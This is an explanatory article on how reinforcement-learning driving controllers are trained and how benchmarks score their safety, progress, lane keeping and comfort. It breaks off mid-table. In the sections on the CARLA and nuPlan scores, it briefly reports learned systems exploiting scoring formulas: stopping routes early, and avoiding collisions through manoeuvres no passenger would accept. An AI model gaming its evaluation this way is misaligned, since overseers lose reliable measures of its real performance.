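# Safety, comfort and efficiency in driving controllers trained by reinforcement learning

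## What is a learned driving controller, and how is it trained?

A driving controller is the software in an automated vehicle that decides how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to turn the wheels. Engineers have traditionally written this software as explicit rules, such as keeping two seconds behind the car ahead. A learned controller replaces the rules with a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning sets those numbers by trial and error. The network drives, usually in a simulator, while a formula scores each moment. A training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

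The formula has to cover everything the designers want the car to do: avoid collisions, keep its lane, ride smoothly, make progress, and sometimes also save fuel or let more traffic through. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) calls these "partly conflicting objectives". For example, a car can avoid collisions by staying parked, but then it makes no progress.

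### Following a car on a motorway

A controller that sets only the speed is the easiest kind to examine. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained one for the I-24 motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, where dense traffic keeps slowing and speeding up. Its main inputs are the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead, and the space gap, which is the distance from the car's front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead. It also receives the car's speed over the last half second, two gap limits, and suggested speeds for points up to a kilometre down the road. It outputs a single acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, but during training the controller picks a new acceleration only once a second and holds it for ten steps. The network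 has four layers of 64 units and roughly 13,000 adjustable numbers.

Speed is the rate at which position changes, in metres per second (30 m/s is 108 km/h). Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, and it is negative when the car brakes. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed; passengers feel it as a jolt. The time gap is the space gap divided by the following car's speed.

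Suppose the controlled car is travelling at 30 m/s, the car ahead is travelling at 28 m/s, and the space gap is 60 metres. The time gap is then 2.0 seconds. The controller outputs −1 m/s² and holds it for one second. The controlled car slows to 29 m/s and covers 29.5 metres while the car ahead covers 28, so the space gap shrinks to 58.5 metres. The time gap grows slightly, to 2.02 seconds, because the controlled car is now slower. If the acceleration changed from 0 to −1 m/s² within one simulation step, the jerk was −10 m/s³. If the change had been spread over the whole second, the jerk would have been −1 m/s³. The limits on this controller's output do not prevent high jerk, and a swing from full acceleration to full braking in a single step would produce −45 m/s³.

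### Reward, return and discounting

The state is everything in the simulated world that affects what happens next. The controller receives only part of it. For example, it has no direct measurement of the car two places ahead. Its action is the acceleration, and its policy is the rule that determines the action from what it observes. After each action, the reward function produces a number. In the I-24 work, that number consists entirely of penalties for fuel burned, the square of the acceleration, gaps outside an allowed range, and long time gaps.

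Training tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over a whole drive, so a policy does better if it accounts for later rewards. With the penalty on squared acceleration, for example, a car that must slow by 3 m/s incurs 9 units of penalty if it brakes at 3 m/s² for one second, but only 3 units if it brakes at 1 m/s² for three seconds. A policy that maximises the return will therefore tend to brake early, even though early braking incurs an immediate penalty.

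Most training programs also discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and the choice of γ matters more than its closeness to 1 suggests. Lichtlé and colleagues used 0.999 with one decision a second, so a reward 50 seconds ahead keeps 95% of its weight. The Xiaomi controller described below uses 0.99 with five decisions a second, and a reward there falls to 95% after one second. At the end of its 22-second training drives a collision counts for about a third of what it would count for now.

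### The training loop

Both controllers learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy in many copies of the simulator and record every observation, action and reward. The policy outputs probabilities over actions, and the program draws from them at random, so similar situations get slightly different treatment.
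2. Estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better things went than expected. A second network, the critic, supplies the expectation. If the critic put the future return at −10, the action earned −0.2, and the critic puts the return from the new state at −9.5, the action did about 0.3 better than expected.
3. Adjust the policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, going over the same recordings several times.
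4. Throw the recordings away and start again with the new policy.

The third step is the delicate one, because the recordings describe the old policy and become less relevant with every adjustment. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated passes often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy is a cap. Write ρ for the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and A for the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

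min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. If the old policy chose gentle braking with probability 0.10 and it turned out well, the formula gives no further credit for raising that probability beyond 0.12. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, training with the cap averaged 0.82. Without it the average was −0.39, mostly because of one task on which training made the robot much worse than random.

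The I-24 controller went through 2,500 rounds of this loop in about six hours on 90 processors. Its critic also received information that no real car would have, such as the simulated car's place in the recorded traffic. The critic can use this information because the vehicle needs only the policy to drive.

### Learning from rewards or from human drivers

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation, in which engineers record human drivers and train a network to reproduce what they did. Imitation needs no reward function. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by Hao He and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, starts from the limits of this approach. Each recording shows only what one driver did, though other actions might have been fine, and the recordings contain few dangerous deviations or recoveries from them. A small error can therefore take the car into a situation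 the recordings do not cover, where the next error is likely to be larger.

Reinforcement learning lets a controller make mistakes and recover from them, but it optimises only what the reward formula contains. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes reward-trained policies that accelerate unnaturally to reach a goal or swerve too sharply to avoid a collision. On a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated drivers with human ones, plain PPO scored 0.33 for realism of motion (speeds and accelerations), while two imitation models scored 0.45 and 0.49. PPO's score rose to 0.41 when the researchers tied it to a model of human driving, partly through a bonus for actions that were likely under that model. Much current work combines reinforcement learning and imitation.

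Controllers learn by trial and error in a simulator because the errors include collisions. A simulator can also supply a large amount of driving quickly. Xiaomi trained its controller in 196,608 simulated worlds running in parallel, for 2,400 rounds of 110 steps, with each step lasting 0.2 seconds. If every drive ran to full length, that is about 330 years of driving, and it took 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. Rare events are also easier to produce in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway.

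A simulator can replay recorded traffic, but the replayed cars don't react to the controller. Waymo considers this insufficient and argues for closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts. In this field, however, "closed-loop" usually means only that the controller's actions change what happens next, so a test can be called closed-loop even if every other car follows the recording. How much the missing reactions matter depends on the task. The I-24 simulation replays the car at the front of the line, which is a mild simplification because drivers seldom respond much to the car behind them. Replaying the surrounding traffic in a merge would be a serious simplification.

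### How much of the driving the controller does

A speed-only controller like the one for I-24 can respond to danger only by changing speed. A second group of controllers also decides when to change lanes. Abouelazm and colleagues count lane changes and turning decisions as the most common uses of reinforcement learning for high-level driving choices. In such designs, the network picks the manoeuvre and conventional software can carry it out. Controllers with the widest scope do full trajectory planning, which means they determine the whole path and the speed along it. They may output a path for other software to follow, or produce it step by step through their own steering and acceleration commands.

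A controller that handles more of the driving has more conflicts between its aims. For example, a car that can steer may avoid an obstacle without braking, but in doing so it may leave its lane or throw its passengers sideways.

Steering also requires the simulator to work out where a command takes the car. A common choice is the kinematic bicycle model. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, it merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that no wheel slips. *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) gives it as three equations:

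- rate of change of x = v cos θ
- rate of change of y = v sin θ
- rate of change of θ = (v / L) tan δ

Here x and y are the coordinates of the rear wheel, θ is the direction the car points, v is its speed, L is the distance between the axles and δ is the steering angle of the front wheel. At each step, the simulator updates the speed and steering angle from the controller's commands, then moves the car according to the equations.

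*Nonholonomic dynamics and control of road vehicles* (2021) points out that the model leaves out mass and moment of inertia. This makes it fast to compute but wrong near the limits of grip. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as suitable for motion planning while sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². Above that limit, the error becomes very large, according to *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020). Xiaomi's simulated car has 3.09 metres between its axles. With the front wheels turned by one degree at 20 m/s, it turns through 6.5 degrees a second and accelerates sideways at 2.3 m/s². At 30 m/s, the same steering angle gives 5.1 m/s², which exceeds the limit of 4.9 m/s² for a road with a friction coefficient of 1. The limit is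 lower on a wet road. A controller trained only on this model has never skidded in training, so its training is least reliable for a hard swerve at motorway speed.

### DriveZero and the recorded human driver

By September 2026, the full-trajectory version had advanced to systems such as *DriveZero*, which is built around a teacher network with 5.7 million parameters. The network receives exact positions for up to 96 road users including itself, a local map, traffic-light states and two points to aim for. Five times a second, it outputs a jerk between −8 and 5 m/s³ and a rate of steering. It started from random parameters and copied no human driving. The recordings supplied starting scenes, goals and traffic. In half of the training worlds, the other cars repeated their recorded movements, and in the rest they moved by a standard car-following formula, which let them react.

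The reward for one step is

hard penalties + goal bonus + (1/110) × the product of six scores

and the last two terms vanish if a hard event ends the drive. A collision costs 1, leaving the road costs 2 or more depending on speed, and reaching the goal earns 0.5 once. The six scores run from 0 to 1 and cover crossing lanes, keeping to the centreline, the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Multiplication is a deliberate choice. If comfort drops to 0.5 while the other five are perfect, the product halves, whereas an average would fall only to 0.92. Over 110 perfect steps the product term adds up to 1, so before discounting a collision costs as much as a whole drive's worth of good manners.

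Val14 is a set of 1,118 fifteen-second scenes from the nuPlan benchmark of recorded city driving. Its score, out of 100, combines safety, progress, rule-following and comfort. With traffic that followed the recording, the teacher scored 95.16 and the replayed human driver scored 93.53. With reactive traffic, the scores were 94.25 and 80.32. The human's recorded path cannot adapt when other cars deviate from the recording, so the wider margin is weak evidence about human driving.

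Even the narrower margin is uncertain, because two papers report scores for the same planner that differ by more than the teacher's lead over the human. *TerraZero* (2026), which covers a rival system, lists the earlier reinforcement-learning planner CaRL at 90.60 on the reactive version of Val14, while *DriveZero* lists it at 93.12. The benchmark score also doesn't account for red lights. When the Xiaomi team added a red-light term to the reward in a separate, smaller training run, violations in scenes where the human had complied fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but the benchmark score fell in all six test settings.

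The teacher depends on exact positions, which cameras do not supply, so a second network learns to drive from camera images by imitating the teacher's trajectories. On another benchmark, a student trained on those trajectories scored 93.61, slightly below the 93.92 of one trained on human trajectories. It scored higher than the human-trained student, at 94.41, only when the teacher also drove the same scenes towards different goals, which no recording of a human can provide. Apart from the I-24 case, much of the value of a reward-trained driver may come from the examples it can generate on demand.

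Xiaomi has also put a version of the teacher on a small fleet, where it takes its input from the vehicles' own object detection and mapping. The team trained this version with self-play, in which copies of the policy drive other cars in the simulation. The team has published a demonstration in dense urban traffic, but no mileage or crash rate.

### Which vehicles on the road use it

Several companies state that reinforcement learning helps train their driving software, though they use it for different purposes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an "inner learning loop" in which the robotaxi company trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, while a separate model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. An onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. By August 2026, Waymo was also describing reinforcement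 learning as one of the techniques used in that layer.

Tesla uses reinforcement learning as one stage of training. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) reproduces the June 2026 release notes for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which list an upgrade to the "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage". The system still requires an attentive driver. Tesla's *Article 39* page, which explains why the system does not fit a UN regulation on driver assistance, describes the core network as learning to imitate good human driving. Most likely, Tesla trains the network by imitation first and then refines it with rewards, although the company does not spell out the division.

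PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, uses self-play to train the policy that proposes trajectories. A rule-based layer called Guardrails then screens the proposals for collisions. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, applies reinforcement learning to decisions that depend on how other road users will respond. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* quotes Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, as calling this the first full commercial use of the academic idea behind it.

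None of these company statements includes a reward function. Outsiders can learn from them that rewards shape the driving, but not how many jolts or minutes of delay carry the same penalty as one collision.

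## How is collision avoidance measured?

The most direct measure is the number of crashes divided by the number of drives, the distance or the time. A percentage of drives means little without their length. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy with which 0.48% of simulated cars collided, in drives lasting at most 9.1 seconds. If every car drove that long, the rate was 1.9 collisions per hour of driving, or one every 19 km at an average of 10 m/s. Cars left the simulation when they reached their goals, so the true hourly rate was higher.

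Crash rates per hour favour slow cars. If two cars each crash once in 20 km, and one averages 10 m/s and the other 5 m/s, the slower car has half as many crashes per hour. Crash rates per kilometre remove that advantage, but they favour cars that drive mostly on motorways, which have few junctions per kilometre.

A measured collision rate can depend far more on the surrounding traffic than on the unit used to report it. Gigaflow is a policy trained by self-play, and its developers reported that it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road) among copies of itself. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator where other software drives the surrounding cars, Gigaflow hit another vehicle about once every 14 km on one set of test routes, according to figures collected in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu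 and Matiisen, 2026). Copies of one policy drive the same way, which probably makes it easier for them to avoid each other.

The simulator's physics also affects the collision count. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' first policy had no limit on jerk when braking or swerving. When they limited acceleration and jerk to the extremes of human driving, the share of cars colliding rose from 0.48% to 1.65%, because the first policy had avoided some collisions through last-second manoeuvres that no passenger would accept.

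### Fault, severity and cars that don't move

A raw count of collisions includes crashes that the controller did little to cause. Sisask and colleagues trained their own self-play policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and examined all 15 vehicle collisions that one of the policies had on CARLA routes. In three, another car rear-ended the policy's car. In one, another car drove head-on into oncoming traffic, and in one the policy's car was already in a collision when the route began. The other ten were five side-swipes, three crashes while overtaking in the oncoming lane and two failures to yield at a four-way stop.

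Some benchmarks therefore count only at-fault collisions. One is nuPlan, which the self-driving company Motional built and Xiaomi used to test its teacher network. Under the rules in Motional's *nuplan-devkit* documentation, a car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front bumper hits a moving road user, or if it has a side collision while not fully inside one lane. It is not at fault if it was stopped or if a moving vehicle hit it from behind.

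Excusing a controller for being hit from behind is reasonable when the other cars replay a recording and cannot brake to avoid it. But this also excuses a controller that causes the collision by braking hard for no reason.

Most counts also don't measure severity. The nuPlan software calculates how much speed the car loses in each at-fault collision, but the score depends only on the number of collisions and what the car hit. A bump at 1 m/s and a crash at 15 m/s into the same vehicle both reduce the score to zero. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a reward function with a penalty proportional to speed² + 0.5, so the penalty for a crash at 15 m/s is about 50 times the penalty for one at 2 m/s.

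A car that never moves causes no at-fault collisions, so researchers usually report a success rate as well. In Rothenhäusler and colleagues' test without comfort limits, 98.74% of cars reached their goals, 0.48% collided and 0.25% left the road. The remaining roughly 0.5% neither crashed nor arrived. Some definitions of success don't require reaching the goal. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of nuPlan with more realistic reactive traffic, defines success as any score above zero, and under nuPlan's rules a car can score above zero by covering just over 20% of the distance the human driver covered.

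### Near misses

Crashes are rare in the output of a good controller, so researchers also measure how close it came to one. Three common measures for car-following use the space gap s, the following car's speed v and the speed u of the car ahead:

- time gap = s / v
- time to collision = s / (v − u), if the following car is faster
- deceleration needed = (v − u)² / 2s, if the following car is faster

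Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 40 metres behind one travelling at 20 m/s. The gap is closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. To avoid a crash, the following car must slow by 10 m/s before the gap closes. If it brakes evenly, the closing speed averages 5 m/s, so it has 8 seconds to slow down and needs to brake only gently, at 1.25 m/s².

The table compares this with two more dangerous situations.

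| Following car at 30 m/s | Time gap | Time to collision | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m behind a car at 20 m/s | 1.3 s | 4 s | 1.25 m/s² |
| 10 m behind a car at 30 m/s | 0.33 s | infinite | 0 |
| 60 m from a stationary queue | 2 s | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² |

In the second row, the car is tailgating, and only the time gap shows the danger. Because the speeds are equal, the time to collision is infinite and the deceleration needed is zero. Both values hold only if the car ahead keeps its speed. If that car brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does the same one second later, they collide about 2.2 seconds after the first car starts braking.

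In the third row, the car needs an emergency stop even though the time gap is a reasonable 2 seconds, because the time gap ignores the speed of whatever is ahead. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision as a risk measure for a similar reason: a low time to collision requires an immediate response, whereas a short time gap may not. This makes time to collision suitable for an alarm, but a controller judged only on that measure could tailgate indefinitely without being penalized.

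The deceleration figure is also weak because it assumes that braking starts immediately. In the third row, a one-second delay leaves 30 metres and doubles the figure to 15 m/s², which is more than the 9.8 m/s² that tyres can provide on a road with a friction coefficient of 1.

A fixed threshold for time to collision also permits greater risk at higher speeds. Motional's documentation sets nuPlan's limit at 0.95 seconds. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s reaches that limit 9.5 metres away and must brake at 5.3 m/s² to avoid a collision. At 30 m/s, it reaches the limit 28.5 metres away and would have to brake at an impossible 15.8 m/s².

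Post-encroachment time, designed for crossing paths, is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path at 3.0 seconds and the car reaches that spot at 3.8 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Time to collision may not detect this near miss, because the two never touch if both keep their speeds. Post-encroachment time can miss a near collision when the car makes an emergency stop just before the crossing and waits. The car then reaches the spot several seconds later, so the interval is long even though the car came close to hitting the pedestrian.

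In 64 crosswalk scenes with a pedestrian walking across on a fixed path, Sisask and colleagues' policy stopped in 14%, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15% and passed behind in 71%, which they count as yielding. Measuring the time gap would help here, because passing one second behind a pedestrian is very different from passing five seconds behind, and the percentages don't separate the two.

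Steering makes collision risk harder to measure, because simple formulas treat the road as a line. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) shows a car making a narrow turn close to a stationary car. Its time to collision briefly falls below the threshold, although the manoeuvre is safe and common among human drivers.

*Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Font and colleagues, 2025) instead draws an ellipse around each vehicle and measures the area where two ellipses overlap. The ellipse extends lengthways from the vehicle's centre by half the vehicle's length plus the distance it would travel at its current speed in a chosen number of seconds. Because the formula uses each car's own speed, it detects tailgating even when both cars are moving at the same speed. It can also be too sensitive.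 If the chosen time is 1.5 seconds, the ellipses of two cars travelling at 30 m/s overlap whenever the space between the cars is under 90 metres, a time gap of 3 seconds.

### The CARLA driving score

Benchmarks combine collision avoidance with progress, and sometimes comfort, so that a parked car cannot win. On CARLA's public leaderboard, the score for a route is

percentage of route completed × 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

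where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives coefficients of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic adds up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route. Distance driven off-road earns nothing. There is no comfort term, and the final score is the average over all routes.

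A car that completes a route but hits one vehicle scores 100/1.7, or 58.8. A second such collision reduces the score to 41.7 and a third to 32.3. The first collision therefore lowers the score by 41 points and the third by only 9.

CARLA introduced this formula in March 2025 because participants had learned to stop early. Under the previous formula, the score multiplier shrank exponentially with the number of infractions. Suppose a car commits one infraction in every tenth of the route, and each multiplies its score by 0.7. It scores 10.3 if it stops after 30% of the route, but 2.8 if it finishes. Under the new formula, with a coefficient of 0.4, the same car scores 13.6 if it stops at 30% and 20 if it finishes.

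Stopping early can still raise a car's average score when the danger is concentrated later in the route. According to CARLA, early stopping will no longer work, but that is true only when infractions come at a steady rate. A car that has completed 90% of a route without an infraction has 90 points. If it continues, it finishes with 100 points if it has no infractions and 58.8 if it hits a vehicle. Stopping therefore gives the higher average score whenever the chance of that crash exceeds about 24%.

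A combined score can also fall even when a policy crashes less often per kilometre. Sisask and colleagues ran two of their policies on the LAV benchmark, a set of CARLA routes. One completed 52% of the distance and scored 27. The other completed 80% and hit other vehicles less than half as often per kilometre, but it had more than three times as many red-light violations and scored 17.

The researchers inspected 110 of that policy's red-light violations in their CARLA tests and estimated that 84% happened after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, whereas their training penalised only crossing the line on red. Much of the lower score may therefore come from this difference in how a violation is defined.

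### The nuPlan score and the price of comfort

The closed-loop score for one nuPlan scene is a product of multipliers and a weighted average:

M × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

Progress is the distance covered along the human driver's route divided by the distance the human covered, capped at 1. The time-to-collision term is 1 if the time to collision stays above 0.95 seconds throughout the scene and 0 otherwise. The speed-limit term falls gradually as speeding increases. Comfort is 1 if the ride always stays within limits on acceleration, jerk and turning, and 0 otherwise.

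M is zero after an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. It is also zero if the car leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 metres against traffic, or makes less than 20% of the human's progress. One collision with an object such as a traffic cone halves the score. Motional's table also lists a weight of 5 for driving direction, but direction is a multiplier in the accompanying text and in the formula above.

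An uncomfortable ride loses 2/16 of the score. Each percentage point of progress is worth 0.05/16, so 40 points of progress make up for an uncomfortable ride. For example, a car that covers the human's full distance but jolts its passengers scores 14/16, or 0.875, the same as a car that covers only 60% of the distance smoothly, if both pass everything else.

A close approach lowers the score more. A car that covers the whole distance but once lets the time to collision fall below 0.95 seconds scores 11/16, or 0.69. The rule against parking works, but a car that covers just over 20% of the distance and does everything else correctly still scores higher, at 0.75.

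Within a scene, no amount of progress compensates for an at-fault crash with a vehicle. The final score is an average across scenes, so progress in other scenes can offset the crash. A crash lowers a scene's score by 1 and an uncomfortable ride lowers it by 0.125, so one crash lowers the average as much as eight uncomfortable rides. The Xiaomi teacher's lead over the replayed human driver, 1.63 points out of 100, could come from avoiding a crash in another 1.6% of scenes or from riding comfortably in another 13%.

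Low scores also need interpreting. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that describes nuPlan, includes a baseline that drives in a straight line at constant speed, slowing only if it exceeds a maximum. This baseline scored 0.32 out of 1 with replayed traffic and 0.37 with reactive traffic. A simple car-following rule scored 0.73 and 0.76, though it may have had an advantage with the reactive traffic, which used a similar rule.

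### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM also uses recorded city driving, but it evaluates a planned four-second trajectory instead of letting the controller drive continuously. Cao and colleagues give the formula for version 2, whose score goes by the name Extended Predictive Driver Model Score:

M × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

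Here M is the product of the scores for at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. History comfort checks the planned ride after joining it to the previous 1.5 seconds of human driving, and extended comfort checks that successive plans agree. Failing either one lowers the score as much as losing 40 points of progress, as failing comfort does in nuPlan, and failing both is equivalent to losing 80.

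NAVSIM measures progress against a different baseline from nuPlan's. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), it divides the car's progress by either that progress or a rule-based reference planner's, whichever is larger. A car can therefore lose points for going less far than the reference planner, even if it went as far as the human driver.

NAVSIM also gives a planner full marks on any measure that the human driver failed in the same scene. Cao and colleagues introduced this filter to handle cases like the narrow turn, and wrong labels. In one scene, a truck hid a traffic light and the data labelled it red although it was green. But the filter doesn't check whether the planner failed for the same reason as the human, so a planner can also get full marks despite a real mistake.

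The full test has two stages. The first scores a plan made from the real scene. The second scores plans made from artificial views of nearby positions, with more weight on those close to where the first plan ended. The final score is the product of the two, so 0.9 in each stage gives 0.81. In Cao and colleagues' comparison of different planners, the two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop score (R² = 0.80). It is therefore a useful substitute for the nuPlan score when ranking planners, though it shares any fault in that score.

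Researchers still use this formula, and *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* reported results with it in November 2026. Published scores are not always comparable, because some come from only the first stage, and *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores calculated before and after a correction to the human filter.

### Searching for failures

Ordinary traffic rarely produces the situations that test collision avoidance hardest, so researchers also construct them. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which two cars approached a junction or roundabout and would have collided if both had kept their speeds. Their policy drove both cars without a collision. But in 59% of the scenes, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, which had a stop line. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the result changed in only one scene. The policy had learned to avoid other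 cars without learning which car had priority, and a human driver on the main road might not give way.

Training can also include bad drivers. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car its own collision penalty, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Cars with penalties below 0.1 made up about a tenth of the traffic, but 49% of collisions involved at least one of them. Including such drivers makes dangerous encounters more frequent without anyone having to script each one.

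Another method is to test planners on scenes where existing planners fail. Cao and colleagues chose the 450 real scenes in NAVSIM's hard test partly by hand and partly from the failures of leading planners, then added 5,462 artificial ones. Choosing scenes this way makes the test harder, but it may favour a new planner whose weaknesses differ from those of the planners used to select them.

A fully adversarial test trains an opponent to cause a crash. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran this kind of test in a racing simulator. Their adversary earned 200 points for hitting the car under test and lost points according to its distance from that car, so it learned to close in. They trained one adversary against a learned controller and another against a conventional controller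 that plans ahead using a model of the car.

Over 100 runs, the adversary took an average of 51.31 seconds to hit the learned controller and 22.44 seconds to hit the conventional one. It also needed 890 practice drives to train against the learned controller, compared with 470 for the conventional one. These results favour the learned controller, but the adversary's final return was higher against it, which Behzadan and Munir interpret as a sign of weaker robustness. The test also didn't separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones, and a car trying to cause a crash can sometimes succeed whatever the other driver does.

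Adversarial tests are good for finding weaknesses and comparing controllers under the same attack. Their crash rates are not estimates of crash rates on the road, because the tests search for situations that ordinary traffic rarely produces. A search that finds no crash also does not prove that none exists, since a better-trained adversary might find one.

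## How are lane keeping and comfort measured?

Four measures describe how well a car keeps its lane. Lateral offset is the distance from the car's centre to the centre line of its lane. Heading error is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction of the lane. A lane departure occurs when a wheel crosses a lane marking. The off-road rate is the share of drives in which the car leaves the drivable surface.

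Offset alone may not show that a car is about to leave its lane. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has zero offset and 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If it is travelling at 30 m/s with a heading error of 2 degrees, it drifts sideways at 30 × sin 2°, or about 1 m/s, and a wheel reaches the marking in under 0.8 seconds.

The off-road rate is the coarsest of the four measures. It does not count a car that drifts into the oncoming lane, because that car is still on the road. Rothenhäusler and colleagues remove a car from their simulation as soon as it leaves the drivable area, so their rate does not distinguish a car with one wheel on the verge from one heading into a field.

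Lane-keeping scores usually allow some deviation. The documentation of the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, sets a limit of 0.5 metres from the route's centre line and allows a car to exceed it for up to 2.0 seconds at a time. It also allows a grace period of one second before and after a lane change. The 1.9-metre-wide car exceeds the distance limit while its side is still 0.3 metres inside the marking. But it passes if it drifts a metre from the centre and returns within two seconds, even though its wheels have crossed the line.

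### Swerving around an obstacle

Suppose a parked van sticks half a metre into the lane. A car in the centre of the lane would pass it with 0.3 metres to spare. A careful driver would move over by 0.7 metres to leave a metre of clearance, and would still be inside the lane.

A reward function that penalises offset from the lane centre gives a car a lower score for moving over to leave a van more room. If the penalty is 0.1 per metre of offset at each 0.1-second step, driving 0.7 metres off centre for three seconds reduces the reward by 2.1 units. Staying centred incurs no penalty, even if the car passes 0.3 metres from the van, because the simulator only counts contact as a collision. Unless another term rewards clearance, training will favour the close pass. A car that stays 0.7 metres from the centre for more than two seconds also fails the Autoware limit.

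Lane keeping can also be measured against a human driver's position instead of the centre line. *NuPlan* (2021), the original plan for the nuPlan benchmark, included lateral position error relative to a human. If the human moved over for a van, a controller that does the same is not penalised, but one that passes safely on a slightly different line still shows an error.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of systems that keep a car in its lane for extended periods without driver input, at up to 130 km/h. A United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. The system must ensure that the car "does not unintentionally cross any lane marking", which leaves an exception for intentional crossings. The outer edge of the front tyre must not cross the outer edge of the marking.

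A car with adequate sensors to the front, side and rear may cross a marking intentionally to change lanes, avoid a collision, make room for emergency vehicles or get around an obstacle that partly blocks the lane. It may cross to get around an obstacle only if a normal lane change is impossible and the manoeuvre adds no risk. The car must aim to add no more than 1.0 m/s² of sideways acceleration to what the bend already produces. If it crosses the marking by more than a metre, it must first assess the neighbouring lane as it would for a lane change.

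The word "unintentionally" can be hard to apply to a network that outputs steering directly, because it may leave no record of whether a lane crossing was intended. A network that selects manoeuvres has an explicit action for changing lanes, so an inspector can check whether it selected that action. Under the regulation, the lane change procedure begins when the indicator comes on, which gives an outward sign of intent for lane changes.

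### What passengers feel

Passengers can't feel constant speed, but they can feel acceleration. When a car brakes at 3 m/s², the seat and belt push on a 70-kilogram passenger with a force of 210 newtons, about the weight of 21 kilograms. The passenger feels that force, and the inner ear also responds to the acceleration. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, determines how quickly the force changes and therefore how much time the passenger has to brace.

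Comfort limits depend on whom researchers ask and what they measure. The Occupant's Preference Metric, from *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (2020) by Bae and colleagues, limits forward acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration, longitudinal jerk and lateral jerk. It has three profiles, each lying strictly inside the next. The public-transport profile is based on data about standing passengers losing their balance, the normal profile on thresholds for seated occupants, and the aggressive profile on the observed extremes of human driving. The paper shows the full bands in a chart.

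The nuPlan limits instead come from fitting thresholds to recorded expert driving, according to Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) in *Comfortably Stuck*. The limits cover acceleration along and across the car, jerk along the car, total jerk, yaw rate (how fast the car turns) and yaw acceleration.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also has two relevant standards. ISO 22179 covers adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, point out that the standard gives no empirical grounds for its limits. Their summary lists the looser limits under 20 m/s, but those limits apply at low speeds. ISO 2631 gives a method for rating vibration and shock, but does not set a limit for each manoeuvre.

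The table gives acceleration in m/s² and jerk in m/s³.

| Limits | Speeding up | Braking | Sideways | Jerk | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public transport, Hoberock (1976) | 1.08–1.47 | 1.08–1.47 | – | 2.94 | Survey of research on passenger comfort |
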